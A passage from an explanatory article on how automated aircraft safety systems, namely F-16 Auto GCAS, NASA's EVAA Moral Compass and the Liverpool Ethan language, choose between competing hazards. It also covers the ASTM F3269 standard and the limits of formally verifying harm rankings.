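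The F-16 cases need much less guesswork. The software acts only when an immediate pull-up is barely enough to avoid a crash, so a pilot who reacted a few seconds later would have hit the ground. In one case Shapiro describes, a student passed out in a turn of more than 8 g, and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet was less than four seconds from impact when it rolled upright and climbed, and the instructor learned only from the recording that the software had done it.

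Fabara (2012) counts 34 F-16 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, or nearly two a year. The system saved 13 pilots in about 12 years, or roughly one a year, which is plausible given that only part of the fleet carried it. About a third of F-16s still lacked it when Popular Science reported on the F-22 cases. The system has already saved more than the 10 lives the Air Force had predicted it would save over the F-16's remaining service life.

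The FAA VAIL Project goes further and claims that the F-16 had no such accident for more than eight years after installation. This can be true only of jets with the system, because F-16s without it kept crashing.

### Accidents it did not prevent

Two F-16 pilots died in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing the system. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico and the other lost his bearings on a landing approach in the Middle East. Auto GCAS might not have saved the second pilot even if his jet had carried it, because the system goes into standby once the landing gear is down. Every normal landing takes the jet towards the ground, and Griffin and colleagues describe a study which found that automatic recoveries during landing would probably cause too many nuisance fly-ups. Do Not Interfere therefore leaves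 pilots without protection during landing, which several F-16 operators had asked for.

Popular Science also mentions a member of the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, who died in 2018 after losing consciousness during training. It does not specify whether his jet had a working Auto GCAS.

Older F-16s have analogue flight controls with no software to update, so engineers had to design a hybrid computer for them. Taiwan flies many of these jets. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) lists fatal crashes in 2018, 2020 and 2022. In the first, an F-16 hit a mountain after faulty guidance from controllers, and in the other two, the pilots passed out. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot passed out and his jet fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before radio calls from another pilot woke him.

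A month later, Captain Hsin Po-yi disappeared off Taiwan's east coast during a night flight. He had reported a fault in his mission computer that stopped him from seeing his flight path or altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The loss led Taiwan to press the United States for faster installation. But Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, told NOWnews that Auto GCAS could not have worked on that flight because it relies on data from the same computer. If he is right, Do No Harm would have required the system to stay inactive, since a pull-up based on bad data could have flown the jet into the sea.

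## NASA's Moral Compass software

Auto GCAS guards only against collision with the ground, so it never has to rank one hazard above another. An uncrewed cargo aircraft also has to avoid other traffic and forbidden airspace, so EVAA runs several monitors at once, and the Moral Compass selects which one controls the aircraft.

### From a hazard to an autopilot command

NASA adapted EVAA's monitors for avoiding the ground and other aircraft from fighter software. Other monitors keep the aircraft away from obstacles or inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map. A forced-landing function selects a landing site when the aircraft can't stay in the air. In *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, Skoog also lists monitors for keeping away from people and protecting their privacy.

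Skoog explained to Aviation Week how the Moral Compass chooses which monitor gets control. When a monitor predicts that the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit, it works out what would happen if it did not get control. It then scores that outcome using the rules of behaviour, which are programmed instructions that give each kind of harm a weight. NASA calls this score the consequence. The Moral Compass compares the consequences and gives control to the monitor with the highest one.

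The Moral Compass only finds the largest number in a short list. People make the moral judgements when they write the rules of behaviour.

The chosen monitor requests a type of manoeuvre, such as a climbing turn to the left. In Hook and Skoog's design, a command coupler translates the request into target values that an ordinary autopilot can follow, presumably a heading and an altitude. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), NASA's report on the project, describes the coupler as the layer that contains everything specific to one aircraft type. Engineers who move EVAA to a new aircraft can then keep most of the software unchanged, though they still have to measure how much room the aircraft needs to turn and climb.

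Bad data could make the whole process fail, so EVAA also checks both its sensors and its monitors for faults and contradictory readings. Hook and Skoog added a second switch so that the monitors could keep working in an emergency after the data had become less reliable. Auto GCAS goes inactive in some of these situations and leaves the flying to the pilot, but an uncrewed aircraft may have nobody to take over.

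### Why the monitors are separate

Skoog favors separate monitors mainly because, he argues, a single program covering every hazard would be as hard to certify as the artificial intelligence it was supposed to keep safe. With five hazards that can each arise in ten ways, testing five separate monitors takes 50 tests, but testing a single program could involve 100,000 combinations. Hook and Skoog add that several simple systems are more robust than a complex one, presumably because a fault in the geofence monitor leaves the ground monitor working.

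Even with separate monitors, an aircraft can face a hillside and another aircraft at the same moment, and testing each monitor alone won't show what the Moral Compass does then. Engineers who worked on the industry standard for run-time assurance seem to have had the same concern. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues ended *ASTM F3269* by asking researchers to study the choice between competing monitors in greater detail.

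By 2021, the monitors were also less separate than they appear in the design. Skoog said the latest version used the same collision-avoidance code for terrain, aircraft, obstacles and airspace. Sharing code makes new monitors easier to add, and he thought his team could add weather avoidance to the simulator in less than four weeks. But a mistake in the shared code could disable every monitor that uses it.

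### A conflict between the ground and another aircraft

Suppose that the cargo aircraft is flying at 100 feet a second (about 60 knots) towards an empty ridge. A left turn would clear the ridge, but a light aircraft with two people aboard is approaching on that side. On the right are more of the ridge, a radio mast and a no-fly zone. With invented weights, the monitors might report:

| Monitor | Manoeuvre requested | Consequence if refused |
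| --- | --- | --- |
| Other aircraft | turn right | 90 |
| Ground | turn left | 40 |
| Airspace boundary | turn left | 35 |
| Obstacles | turn left | 25 |

The Moral Compass selects the highest value, 90, and the cargo aircraft turns right. The three requests for a left turn total 100, so a method that added them would have turned the aircraft left, towards the two people. Because EVAA doesn't add values, no number of lesser hazards can override a greater one.

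The cargo aircraft can survive turning right. Suppose it takes five seconds to get clear of the other aircraft, which brings the ridge up to 500 feet closer, and the left turn needs 600 feet. If the ground monitor made its request 1,200 feet from the ridge, 700 feet remain when the traffic has passed. The ground monitor then has the highest consequence, and the aircraft turns left in time. If the ground monitor made its request at 700 feet, only 200 feet remain and the aircraft crashes.

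A drone that waited until the last moment to act, as Auto GCAS does, would rarely have two monitors requesting control at once, but when it did, it would have little time to deal with both hazards. That gives designers another reason to make an uncrewed aircraft's monitors act earlier.

### Is the ranking strict?

NASA says that EVAA puts people above property and property above the mission. The Moral Compass will follow that order if every number for harm to people is higher than every number for property damage, and every number for property damage is higher than every number for a failed mission. This condition is fairly easy to meet because the software takes the largest number. A 51 for harm to people outranks property damage rated 50, however many 50s there are, whereas in a weighted sum two 50s would outweigh it.

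But EVAA's structure does not guarantee those gaps. Skoog emphasised that the architecture does not dictate the weighting. It accepts rules of behaviour from a regulator or whoever else has authority over the place where the aircraft flies. If that authority scored the loss of a drone with an expensive radar at 95, the ground monitor would take priority in the conflict above, and the drone would turn towards the light aircraft even though every part of the software was working correctly. NASA's ranking therefore belongs to one set of rules, and another user of EVAA could load a different set.

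How the software handles probability matters just as much. Suppose a right turn would certainly destroy the drone, while a left turn has a 10% chance of hitting the light aircraft. If the monitors report only how bad each outcome would be, the collision still counts as 90 and the drone turns right. If they multiply by the probability, the collision counts as 9 against 40 for the ridge, and the drone turns left. This creates a 10% chance of killing two people to save the drone, which strict priority forbids.

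Descriptions of EVAA differ on whether the consequence includes probability. In his spoken account, Skoog describes the consequences of refusing a monitor without mentioning probability. But he calls the method "risk-based" in his slides, and NASA describes the Moral Compass as "weighing the odds of safety". If the consequence does include probability, the ranking is only approximately strict, even with large gaps between the levels.

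Strict priority taken literally would ground the aircraft, but reporting severity alone would not, because each monitor's safety limit acts as a risk threshold. A monitor sends no request until that limit is near, so the tiny risk from an aircraft ten miles away never reaches the Moral Compass.

Another problem is that the same hazard can threaten different things in different places. Skoog's slides label a collision in the air "loss of life" and a collision with the ground "loss of property". Those labels are right for a drone that might hit a crewed aircraft over a desert, but wrong for a drone falling on a suburb or two drones colliding where nobody is underneath. EVAA's stored maps include information on risk, so the ground monitor could report a higher number over houses. The rules would protect people better if they attached weights to the likely victims instead of to the type of collision.

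### Does serving the gravest hazard first do the least harm?

It often does, but the method is flawed because the consequence measures the harm expected if a monitor is refused control and doesn't account for how much of that harm the monitor could prevent.

Suppose the cargo aircraft has a 3% chance of hitting the light aircraft and killing both people aboard, which is 0.06 expected deaths. A right turn this late would only reduce the chance to 2.5%, or 0.05 expected deaths. The cargo aircraft also has a 4% chance of killing a walker on the ground, or 0.04 expected deaths, and a left turn would remove that risk.

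| Monitor given control | Expected deaths in the light aircraft | Expected deaths on the ground | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other aircraft | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| People on the ground | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |

The traffic monitor reports the higher consequence, so it gets control, and the total risk to people is 50% higher than it needed to be. Multiplying by probability doesn't change the result, because the traffic hazard ranks higher either way, with two deaths against one, or 0.06 expected deaths against 0.04. The Moral Compass doesn't add hazards together, which protected the light aircraft in the earlier example but can do harm when the lesser hazards also threaten people. Two hazards of 0.04 expected deaths each are worse together than one of 0.06, but the Moral Compass would respond to the single larger one.

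The method can also miss a good compromise. In the ridge example, a steep climb straight ahead might clear both the ridge and the light aircraft, but with less room to spare than either monitor would choose on its own. If each monitor requests only its preferred manoeuvre, neither requests the climb. EVAA may partly address this. Skoog's diagram of the Moral Compass includes the label "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence", which suggests that monitors can also rule manoeuvres out. The traffic monitor could then exclude the left turn and the ground monitor the right turn, leaving the climb.

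A more thorough method would predict the result of every available manoeuvre for every hazard and choose the least harmful manoeuvre, but that requires the large, interconnected program Skoog set out to avoid. His simpler rule takes very little computing, and after an accident investigators could see why the aircraft turned by reading a few numbers. The rule is reasonable when one danger is far worse than the others, as when an empty drone threatens a crewed aircraft, but it is harder to defend when every option endangers people.

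### Giving up the aircraft

When a drone can avoid either a crewed aircraft or the ground but not both, EVAA's logic has the drone sacrifice itself, because the rules give its loss the lower number. If the other aircraft were also a drone, the case for a sacrifice would be much weaker, since a collision might destroy only property.

Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project that builds the sacrifice of the aircraft more directly into its design. The German Aerospace Center's ALAADy, a study of automated cargo flights at low altitude, confines the aircraft to a geofence around unpopulated land. If the aircraft crosses the boundary, the safety system ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. The system doesn't have to compare consequences during the flight, because the designers have already decided that the safety of people outside the boundary matters more than the aircraft.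 The drawback is that the system may destroy an aircraft that would have crossed the boundary harmlessly and come back.

NASA also wants EVAA to protect crewed light aircraft such as Cessnas. A crash into a hillside means only property damage for an empty drone, but it would probably kill everyone aboard a Cessna. If an installer copied the drone's numerical ratings into the Cessna, the software could fly the pilot into a ridge to avoid entering a no-fly zone rated slightly higher than the ridge. The ratings are therefore as critical to safety as the code, and engineers should check them as carefully for each type of aircraft.

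### Rules that change from place to place

Because the rules of behaviour are separate from the monitors, an aircraft can use different rules in different places. Graham Warwick, who hosted the Aviation Week discussion, gave the example of a delivery drone that crosses empty country in Oklahoma and loads Tulsa's rules, such as those on privacy and noise, when it enters the city's airspace. He also recalled that some people had worried that NASA's test flights would disturb wild animals, and that Skoog had proposed adding this concern to the rules, which only requires giving EVAA a number for animals.

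Warwick thinks seeing drones obey local rules would help the public trust them. That is plausible, since most people will never see a drone avoid a collision, but many will notice if one hovers outside a bedroom window.

Local control could also upset the ranking by accident. Suppose losing the drone counts as 40, and a city assigns 50 to flying low over a school to reduce noise. If the drone could not avoid both, it would crash into an empty field rather than fly low over the school. If the city chose 95, avoiding the school would outrank avoiding the light aircraft. A national regulator could prevent this by reserving the highest numbers for threats to life and limiting cities to a lower range.

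### What the industry standard requires

The standards organization ASTM International issued the first edition of F3269 in October 2017. Hook and Skoog say that ASTM set up the working group to capture the EVAA concept after the FAA took an interest. But the illustration in that edition had a simpler layout than EVAA, and Hook and Skoog's slides list multiple monitors among the features NASA added.

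The second edition, F3269-21, appeared in November 2021, and ASTM lists it as the active one. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, credit the EVAA work with influencing its new requirements for multiple monitors. The standard requires a system with more than one monitor to have an "arbitrator" that chooses between conflicting recommendations, and exactly one source may control the output at any moment. The system must also have a priority scheme for choosing between recovery manoeuvres when several are available. In EVAA, the Moral Compass acts as the arbitrator.

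F3269 does not specify what the priority scheme should put first. A drone programmed to protect itself over a crewed aircraft ought to fail its safety assessment, but it would still have a priority scheme. Compliance with the standard is therefore no evidence that an aircraft puts people above property.

ASTM gives one example of a scheme, choosing the recovery "with the lowest risk outcome". EVAA compares what would happen if each monitor were refused, while ASTM's example compares what would happen after each recovery. With the walker and the light aircraft, ASTM's version would save the walker and give the lower total risk, if the software could estimate the outcomes well enough.

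The standard also advises designers to set an acceptable rate of false alarms and to prevent "chattering", in which control switches rapidly between the mission software and a recovery. Two monitors with nearly equal consequences could cause a similar problem. If their consequence values kept switching between 40 and 41, the aircraft might swing left and right and avoid neither hazard. A designer could fix this by keeping a monitor in control for a minimum time, but that would delay the response to a graver danger.

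### Small-drone flights

Skoog planned to earn the public's trust by sending the aircraft through many hazardous situations, in flight and in simulators, until the data showed that it followed the rules as reliably as a human. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Skoog set out two demonstrations. In early 2017, a drone would fly outside restricted airspace with a geofence, ground and obstacle avoidance, and a forced-landing system. In early 2018, it would fly part of an emergency-response mission with no radio link and no safety pilot ready to take over.

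The team began flight tests on a small drone in May 2017, after running the software on its flight hardware in a simulator. They wanted to see how monitors would interact if engineers had not designed them to work together. One test put the waypoint follower, which steers the drone along a planned route, in conflict with the geofence and ground-avoidance monitors near a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. Skoog lists resolving these conflicts among the project's accomplishments, but does not report the number of runs or failures.

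The flights are good evidence that EVAA could pass control between monitors on a real aircraft, but they are weak evidence for the ranking. The conflict was between an obstacle and boundaries drawn on a map, so the drone never had to choose between saving itself and protecting a person.

The ground monitor also flew without the rest of EVAA. According to NASA, in 2019 the team connected it to a commercial avionics unit and began flight tests on a Lancair, a small crewed aeroplane. Because these tests used only one monitor, they did not require the Moral Compass to choose between monitors.

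### From flight tests to home simulators

The main flight tests were to use the HQ-90, a 120-pound drone that takes off vertically and can stay up for at least 12 hours. NASA divided the work into four builds:

1. EVAA receives data from the sensors but controls nothing.
2. A person throws a switch, and EVAA flies one of its avoidance manoeuvres.
3. The ground and traffic monitors take control when they detect a threat.
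4. Engineers add forced landing, geofencing, route replanning and monitors for the aircraft's own health.

This sequence made sense because the second build measures how much room each manoeuvre takes, and those measurements determine when the monitors should act. The team was preparing to fly the second build when California issued its stay-at-home order in 2020.

The engineers moved the tests into their homes. They connected the full EVAA hardware to X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator, which generated the signals that an aircraft's sensors normally provide. EVAA sent its commands back to the simulated autopilot. The engineers demonstrated the system to defence and FAA officials over Microsoft Teams. Ethan Williams, the software lead, flew with a joystick at home, and EVAA interrupted him when it detected a danger.

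This setup could test the real processor and the Moral Compass's logic, and it let engineers rehearse collisions too dangerous to stage with a crewed aircraft. But a simulated sensor has only the faults that someone thought to program. NASA recognised the limits of simulator data when it discussed certification with the FAA.

NASA's later summary reports that, in simulation and analysis, EVAA avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small drones. It also reports that in rural and wilderness areas, the forced-landing system was at least as safe as a human pilot flying within sight of the aircraft. The team assessed the landing system in several ways, including visiting many of the sites it chose. The summary gives no rates or numbers of trials for either result, so the size of the improvements is unclear. The landing result is also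 weak evidence of how safe the system would be in cities, where people and property are most at risk.

Both results concern how well EVAA handles one hazard. A system could avoid every aircraft in the simulator and still make the wrong choice when avoiding an aircraft meant hitting a house. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* claims that EVAA resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards and could exceed human abilities in highly complex situations, but this is the developers' own assessment. A direct test of the ranking would run thousands of conflicts between harm to people and damage to property, vary the probabilities, and count how often the software protected property instead of people.

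### What flew later

The pandemic kept the team from completing the flight tests, and NASA's summary reports no flight results from the HQ-90. In March 2021, the project flew a different drone, the Alta 8, over a dry lakebed in California, but NASA says those flights collected data for a navigation module. The project seems never to have flown the complete fourth build, in which the landing, traffic and ground functions all competed for control.

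Parts of EVAA did reach other aircraft. Warwick reported in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software* that NASA had delivered the software to several other agencies for possible military and civil use. NASA also used it as "middleware", a layer connecting other programs to the aircraft, in helicopter tests with the manufacturer Sikorsky. In Aerospace America, the journalist Keith Button describes one flight at 2,000 feet over Long Island Sound, when a NASA test pilot and a Sikorsky safety pilot flew an S-76 helicopter towards a planned encounter with a Black Hawk. He reports that the middleware let collision-avoidance software take control of the S-76 at the right time.

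Those flights put EVAA's switching function on a full-size aircraft with people aboard, a considerable step beyond a small drone. But they did not test the ranking, because at 2,000 feet over open water the helicopter could turn away from the Black Hawk without endangering anything else.

Skoog now leads Level 5 Autonomy Labs. Shield AI (2025), a US defence company, says it has worked with his company since autumn 2024 on Resilient Shield, a run-time assurance system with multiple monitors. The system is meant to keep Hivemind, Shield AI's software for flying missions autonomously, within safe limits, and Shield AI reports that flight testing has begun. If Resilient Shield also lets users set the weights, a military customer could rank the mission above the aircraft. That would make sense for an expendable drone, but it would reverse the lower two levels of NASA's ranking.

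## An unmanned aircraft program whose ranking was formally verified

NASA's team planned to earn trust in EVAA by putting it through many hazardous situations, but no set of flights can cover everything the software might meet. Computer scientists at the University of Liverpool tried to prove that a program would always follow its ranking, hoping that such proofs would help a regulator decide whether to certify an aircraft. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) presented Ethan, a programming language for the part of an uncrewed aircraft's software that makes high-level decisions, such as where to land. A journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, followed in 2016.

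### When the normal plans run out

A program written in Ethan keeps lists of goals and beliefs, which are stored facts such as "the brakes have failed". Programmers also give it plans for reacting when a goal or belief changes. Dennis and colleagues assume that these normal plans are ethical, because earlier work had verified that they follow the Rules of the Air, which human pilots must obey. That work covered only a small subset of the rules.

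The ranking matters only when no normal plan applies or the one the aircraft has tried isn't working. The program then sends its goal and a list of relevant concerns, such as "do not collide with people", to a separate route planner. The planner proposes new plans and labels each with the concerns it might violate. The program uses the ranking to pick the least bad plan and, if that fails, tries the next. The planner never receives the ranking, which stays in one small part of the software where engineers can check it.

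Some earlier systems only blocked bad actions. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons that vetoed any use of force that broke a prohibition. Such a hard constraint can work for a weapon, which can hold its fire, but an aircraft that is out of fuel has to come down somewhere. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) points to work like Ethan as a way around this problem, because engineers can check that the software chooses the least bad option when all the available ones are unethical.

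A drawback of Ethan's design is that the aircraft has to try the lawful plan before any other, whereas a human pilot may break a rule at once in an emergency. Two aircraft flying head-on at 100 knots each close the gap by about 340 feet a second, so waiting ten seconds to see whether a turn has worked would use up about 3,400 feet.

### How Ethan compares plans

Dennis and colleagues propose a general ranking that puts harm to people first, then harm to animals, damage to the aircraft itself and damage to property. Designers then write a more specific list for each phase of flight, because the same action can be safe in one phase and dangerous in another. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but not in the air. Each concern on the list has a number, which is higher for worse violations.

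The program compares two plans by the gravest violation in each and chooses the plan whose gravest violation has the lower rank number. If the numbers are equal, it chooses the plan with fewer violations at that rank, and if those counts are equal too, it moves down to the next rank. A plan with violations ranked 3, 3 and 1 therefore beats a plan with a single 4, but loses to a plan with a 3 and a 2.

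This is strict priority, since one violation at rank 4 is worse than any number at rank 3. The ranking does not include the mission, so a plan incurs no penalty for abandoning it.

Ethan compares what could go wrong under each plan, which avoids a weakness in EVAA. In the earlier example with a light aircraft and a walker, EVAA would turn right, although a left turn would lead to fewer expected deaths. Ethan's planner would label the right turn as a danger to both the light aircraft and the walker, and the left turn as a danger only to the light aircraft, so Ethan would turn left.

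### Three emergencies

Dennis and colleagues based three scenarios on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

In the brake-failure scenario, an uncrewed aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, an airport worker has strayed to the right of the runway, and there are runway lights on both sides. The list ranks hitting a crewed aircraft as the worst outcome (4), followed by hitting people (3), hitting airport hardware (2) and damaging the uncrewed aircraft (1). The program turns left, which risks the lights and the uncrewed aircraft (2 and 1). Turning right would risk the worker and the uncrewed aircraft (3 and 1), and going straight on would risk the crewed aircraft (4).

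In the intruder scenario, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on and fails to take the expected evasive action. The Rules of the Air call for a right turn, so the uncrewed aircraft turns right, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans:

| Plan | Concerns it might violate, with ranks |
| --- | --- |
| Turn left | rule on turning right (2) |
| Return to base | collision with an aircraft (4) |
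| Land at once | collision with an aircraft (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |

The program turns left, which breaks a rule but has no collision label. When the intruder matches that turn too, the program compares the remaining plans. They tie at rank 4, but landing also has a violation at rank 3, so the aircraft returns to base and escapes.

In the low-fuel scenario, the aircraft cannot find a safe landing site, and the planner offers three bad ones:

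| Landing site | Concerns it might violate, with ranks |
| --- | --- |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |
| Field with power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), 500-foot low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | people (5), 500-foot low-flying rule (2) |

The program rejects the field with people because landing there involves a violation at rank 5. The road and the power lines tie at rank 4 with one violation each, so the program compares them at rank 3. The aircraft might hit objects on the ground if it landed among the power lines, but not if it landed on the road, so the program chooses the road. It does not compare possible damage to the aircraft, which is at rank 1.

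This choice depends heavily on the word "empty", since traffic could return. If Ethan's planner allowed for that by adding "people" to the road's label, the road would have violations at 5, 4 and 2. It would then rank below even the field that certainly has people in it, and the aircraft would land among the power lines.

### Checking every possible run

Model checking explores every state that a program could reach, given a description of its surroundings, and looks for any that break a stated property, whereas testing runs the program only on selected cases. The Liverpool team used AJPF, an extension of NASA's Java PathFinder tool. AJPF checks the code that will run in operation, as *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) explains, so engineers don't have to trust that a separate model matches the program. They run the check before the aircraft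 flies, so it doesn't slow the aircraft's decisions.

AJPF can prove statements about a program's beliefs, so Dennis and colleagues made Ethan store, as beliefs, which plans were available, which it had tried and which concerns the chosen plan violated. They then checked the intruder scenario, allowing the intruder to appear or vanish at any point and each of the planner's three plans to succeed or fail.

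Dennis and colleagues verified four properties, one for each concern on the list. Under each property, the program chooses a plan that violates the concern only if every plan it has not yet tried violates something at least as serious. Each property took 21 to 25 seconds to verify on an iMac and involved only 54 states, which is a very small problem, and they leave open how well the method would scale. They report no model checking of the brake-failure or low-fuel scenarios in the 2013 paper.

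The four properties also cover less than the full rule for comparing plans. Checking them would expose a program that risked a collision with an aircraft, the gravest concern on the list, while a left turn was still available, but not one that chose the worse of two plans with equally grave violations. For example, all four would still hold if a faulty program landed at once after the left turn failed, instead of returning to base, because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues say that engineers can use further properties of the same kind to establish that the program always picks the best plan.

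Any such proof takes the ranking as given, so a program with a terrible ranking could also pass. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on building verifiable ethics into AI, describes this kind of result as showing that the agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy."

The proof also does not check whether the planner's labels are correct. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand. On a real aircraft, a camera might miss someone lying in a field, and the program would land on them while still following its ranking. The abstract of the 2016 journal version claims only that the agent chooses the most ethical plan "to the best of its beliefs".

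In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher propose keeping the part that applies the ranking separate from the parts that gather evidence. Engineers could then prove the ranking code correct and test the person detector on thousands of images. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) notes that certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted as it did, and compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds to avoid a crash. After an accident, Ethan's stored beliefs could show investigators whether the aircraft had a bad ranking or a bad label.

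A ranking seems easier to verify than a weighted sum. Dennis and Fisher describe a robot from Bristol that scored each possible action with a weighted sum of how close it would bring humans to danger, the robot to danger and the robot to its goal. To verify the system, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, converted the scores into logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. This gives engineers a practical reason to prefer rankings, whatever their ethical merits. But a robot that compares outcomes this way can behave differently from one that adds up scores, so a proof about one does little to verify the other.

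### Two contradictions in the 2013 paper

The printed code for the brake-failure scenario reverses the ranks given in the text:

| Route | Ranks of violations in the text | Ranks of violations in the printed code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn left | 2, 1 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Straight on | 4 | 1 |

With the numbers as printed, going straight on is the best option by a wide margin, so the program would drive into the crewed aircraft to avoid damaging its own aircraft.

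This is probably a misprint, perhaps left over from a version in which 1 was the worst rank. Dennis and colleagues report that the program turned left, and their printed code for the intruder scenario uses the same ranks as the text. Ethan's code is still in the 2024 release of the team's software, according to *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024), so researchers can run it to investigate.

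Even a misprint of this kind would be dangerous in a real aircraft, and a proof might not catch it. The model checker would find the error if engineers wrote the property to be verified from the ranks they intended, but if they copied the ranks from the code, the program would pass verification and still drive into the crewed aircraft.

The other contradiction concerns the aircraft itself, which the general ranking places above property. The brake-failure list ranks airport hardware above the aircraft, and the low-fuel list ranks critical infrastructure and objects on the ground above it. Dennis and colleagues call the specific lists refinements of the general ranking, but on a plain reading, a refinement should add detail without reversing the order. Protecting people could justify ranking runway lights and power lines above ordinary property, but it doesn't explain why every object on the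 ground outranks the aircraft.

In 2024, Dennis and Fisher repeated the general order alongside definitions from the journal version, and they still placed the aircraft above property, so the order does not look like a typing error.

Ranking the aircraft above property would not change the outcome of either scenario, because turning left and landing on the road would still be the best options. The order would matter if the cargo aircraft had to choose between hitting a stranger's truck and ditching in the lake. It would hit the truck under the general ranking and ditch under the order used in the scenarios.

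### What the labels leave out

Ethan records whether a plan violates a concern, but not how badly. Suppose an aircraft can land in a field with 100 people or in one with a single walker and a parked tractor. Landing in either field violates "people" once. With the low-fuel ranks, the crowded field scores 5 and 2, while the walker's field scores 5, 3 and 2 because of the tractor. Ethan would therefore land in the crowded field. The model checker would not report an error, because the ranking requires this choice.

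Ethan ignores probability in the same way. The planner determines how likely a harm must be before it adds a label. If it labelled every risk, however unlikely, every landing site would violate "people" and the choice would depend on the lesser concerns. Labelling only the likelier risks would require a threshold that the proof does not cover. Rulebooks, a later kind of ranking with explicit thresholds, can measure both degree and probability. Dennis and Fisher acknowledged in 2018 that researchers did not yet understand how far labels should include severity and uncertainty.

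Ethan treats colliding with people and colliding with aircraft as separate concerns, although both are about safety. In the brake-failure scenario, it ranks hitting a crewed aircraft as worse than hitting people on the ground. If the left turn were blocked, the program would therefore steer the unmanned aircraft into a group of airport staff to avoid an aircraft with one pilot aboard.

Ethan also assumes that the aircraft is in only one situation at a time. Suppose it is low on fuel when the intruder appears. The low-fuel list ranks people at 5 and has no entry for other aircraft, while the intruder list ranks other aircraft at 4 and has no entry for people. Numbers from different lists can't be compared, so the 5 and the 4 don't show which concern is more serious. Dennis and colleagues accept that overlapping situations would leave some pairs of concerns unranked, and that the program would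 need another way to choose between plans.

### Why approval of a ranking is not enough

A designer could ask pilots, operators and the public to approve the ranking. Dennis and Fisher argue in their 2024 paper that a system built to an approved ranking still needs verification, using the example of a smart home that would not evacuate. Supporters of explicit rankings sometimes argue that further verification is unnecessary because such a system is correct by construction.

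When there is a fire at night, the home can turn on the lights and tell people to leave. Its ethical rules come from the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits some actions with bad side effects but forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because they use electricity, and +10 to people being safe. But people needed the lights to find their way out, so the software treated the lights as a bad means to a good end and ruled out the evacuation. If it had simply added the values, the total would have been +9 and it would have allowed the evacuation.

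Each number looks sensible, and the developers had missed the problem. They could not agree on a fix when they first built the system. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate side effect of the lights being on, rather than as part of how people escape.

Ethan's ranking is much simpler than the smart home's rules, so people who approve it are less likely to miss something, but they could still miss a lot. For example, someone who agreed that people matter most and property least probably would not expect the aircraft to land in a crowd to avoid hitting a tractor.

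Dennis and Fisher relate the problem to the engineering distinction between verification and validation. Verification is checking whether the developers built the system correctly, which for Ethan means whether the program obeys its ranking. The proof in the intruder scenario is an example of verification. Validation is checking whether the developers built the correct system, one whose ranking produces the behaviour people want.

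To validate the program, the researchers suggest choosing situations in which the right action is clear and checking that the program takes it. They did this with a version of the emergency landing that added an empty field. Model checking covered every combination of available sites and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only when no empty field was available. That version used the general ranking, under which the road and the power lines each violate only the property concern, so the two tie and the ranking no longer favours the road.

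Other researchers have asked people to judge the rules or the results. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes academic experts reviewing a care robot's rules for clarity, completeness and agreement with ethical values. The experts generally rated the rules as correct and suggested small changes. But they specialized in areas such as logic, verification and software engineering, and the robot's patients might have raised different objections. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test", which a machine passes if enough of its choices in dilemmas match an ethicist's.

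These methods can miss a bad choice if nobody thinks of the situation that produces it. Software could help by listing every possible comparison for people to review. The five concerns in the low-fuel scenario allow 32 different sets of labels, which make 496 pairs. A panel could review them all in a few days. But the labels don't show how many people are in each field. The choice between the crowd and the walker would appear as "people and low flying" against "people, objects and low flying", and the program's answer would look reasonable to anyone who didn't ask about the number of people.

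## Choosing where to land in an emergency

Ethan would land in a crowd to avoid a tractor because Ethan's labels record whether people are in a field but not how many. A planner can avoid that mistake by estimating how many people each landing would kill or hurt. EVAA's forced-landing function has to make the same kind of comparison.

### Estimating the harm at each site

The usual formula for expected casualties on the ground multiplies four numbers:

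expected casualties = chance of coming down there × area hit × people per unit area × chance that the impact kills a person in that area

The area an aircraft hits depends on how it comes down. A drone that drops straight down hits little more than its own outline, while one that glides in sweeps a long strip. The probability that a person in that area dies depends on the aircraft's weight and speed, and planners reduce it for people under a roof or in a car, which absorbs part of the impact. Planners who also count serious injuries need a higher figure. The simplest models assume that everyone in the area dies, which exaggerates the danger of a light drone and ignores shelter.

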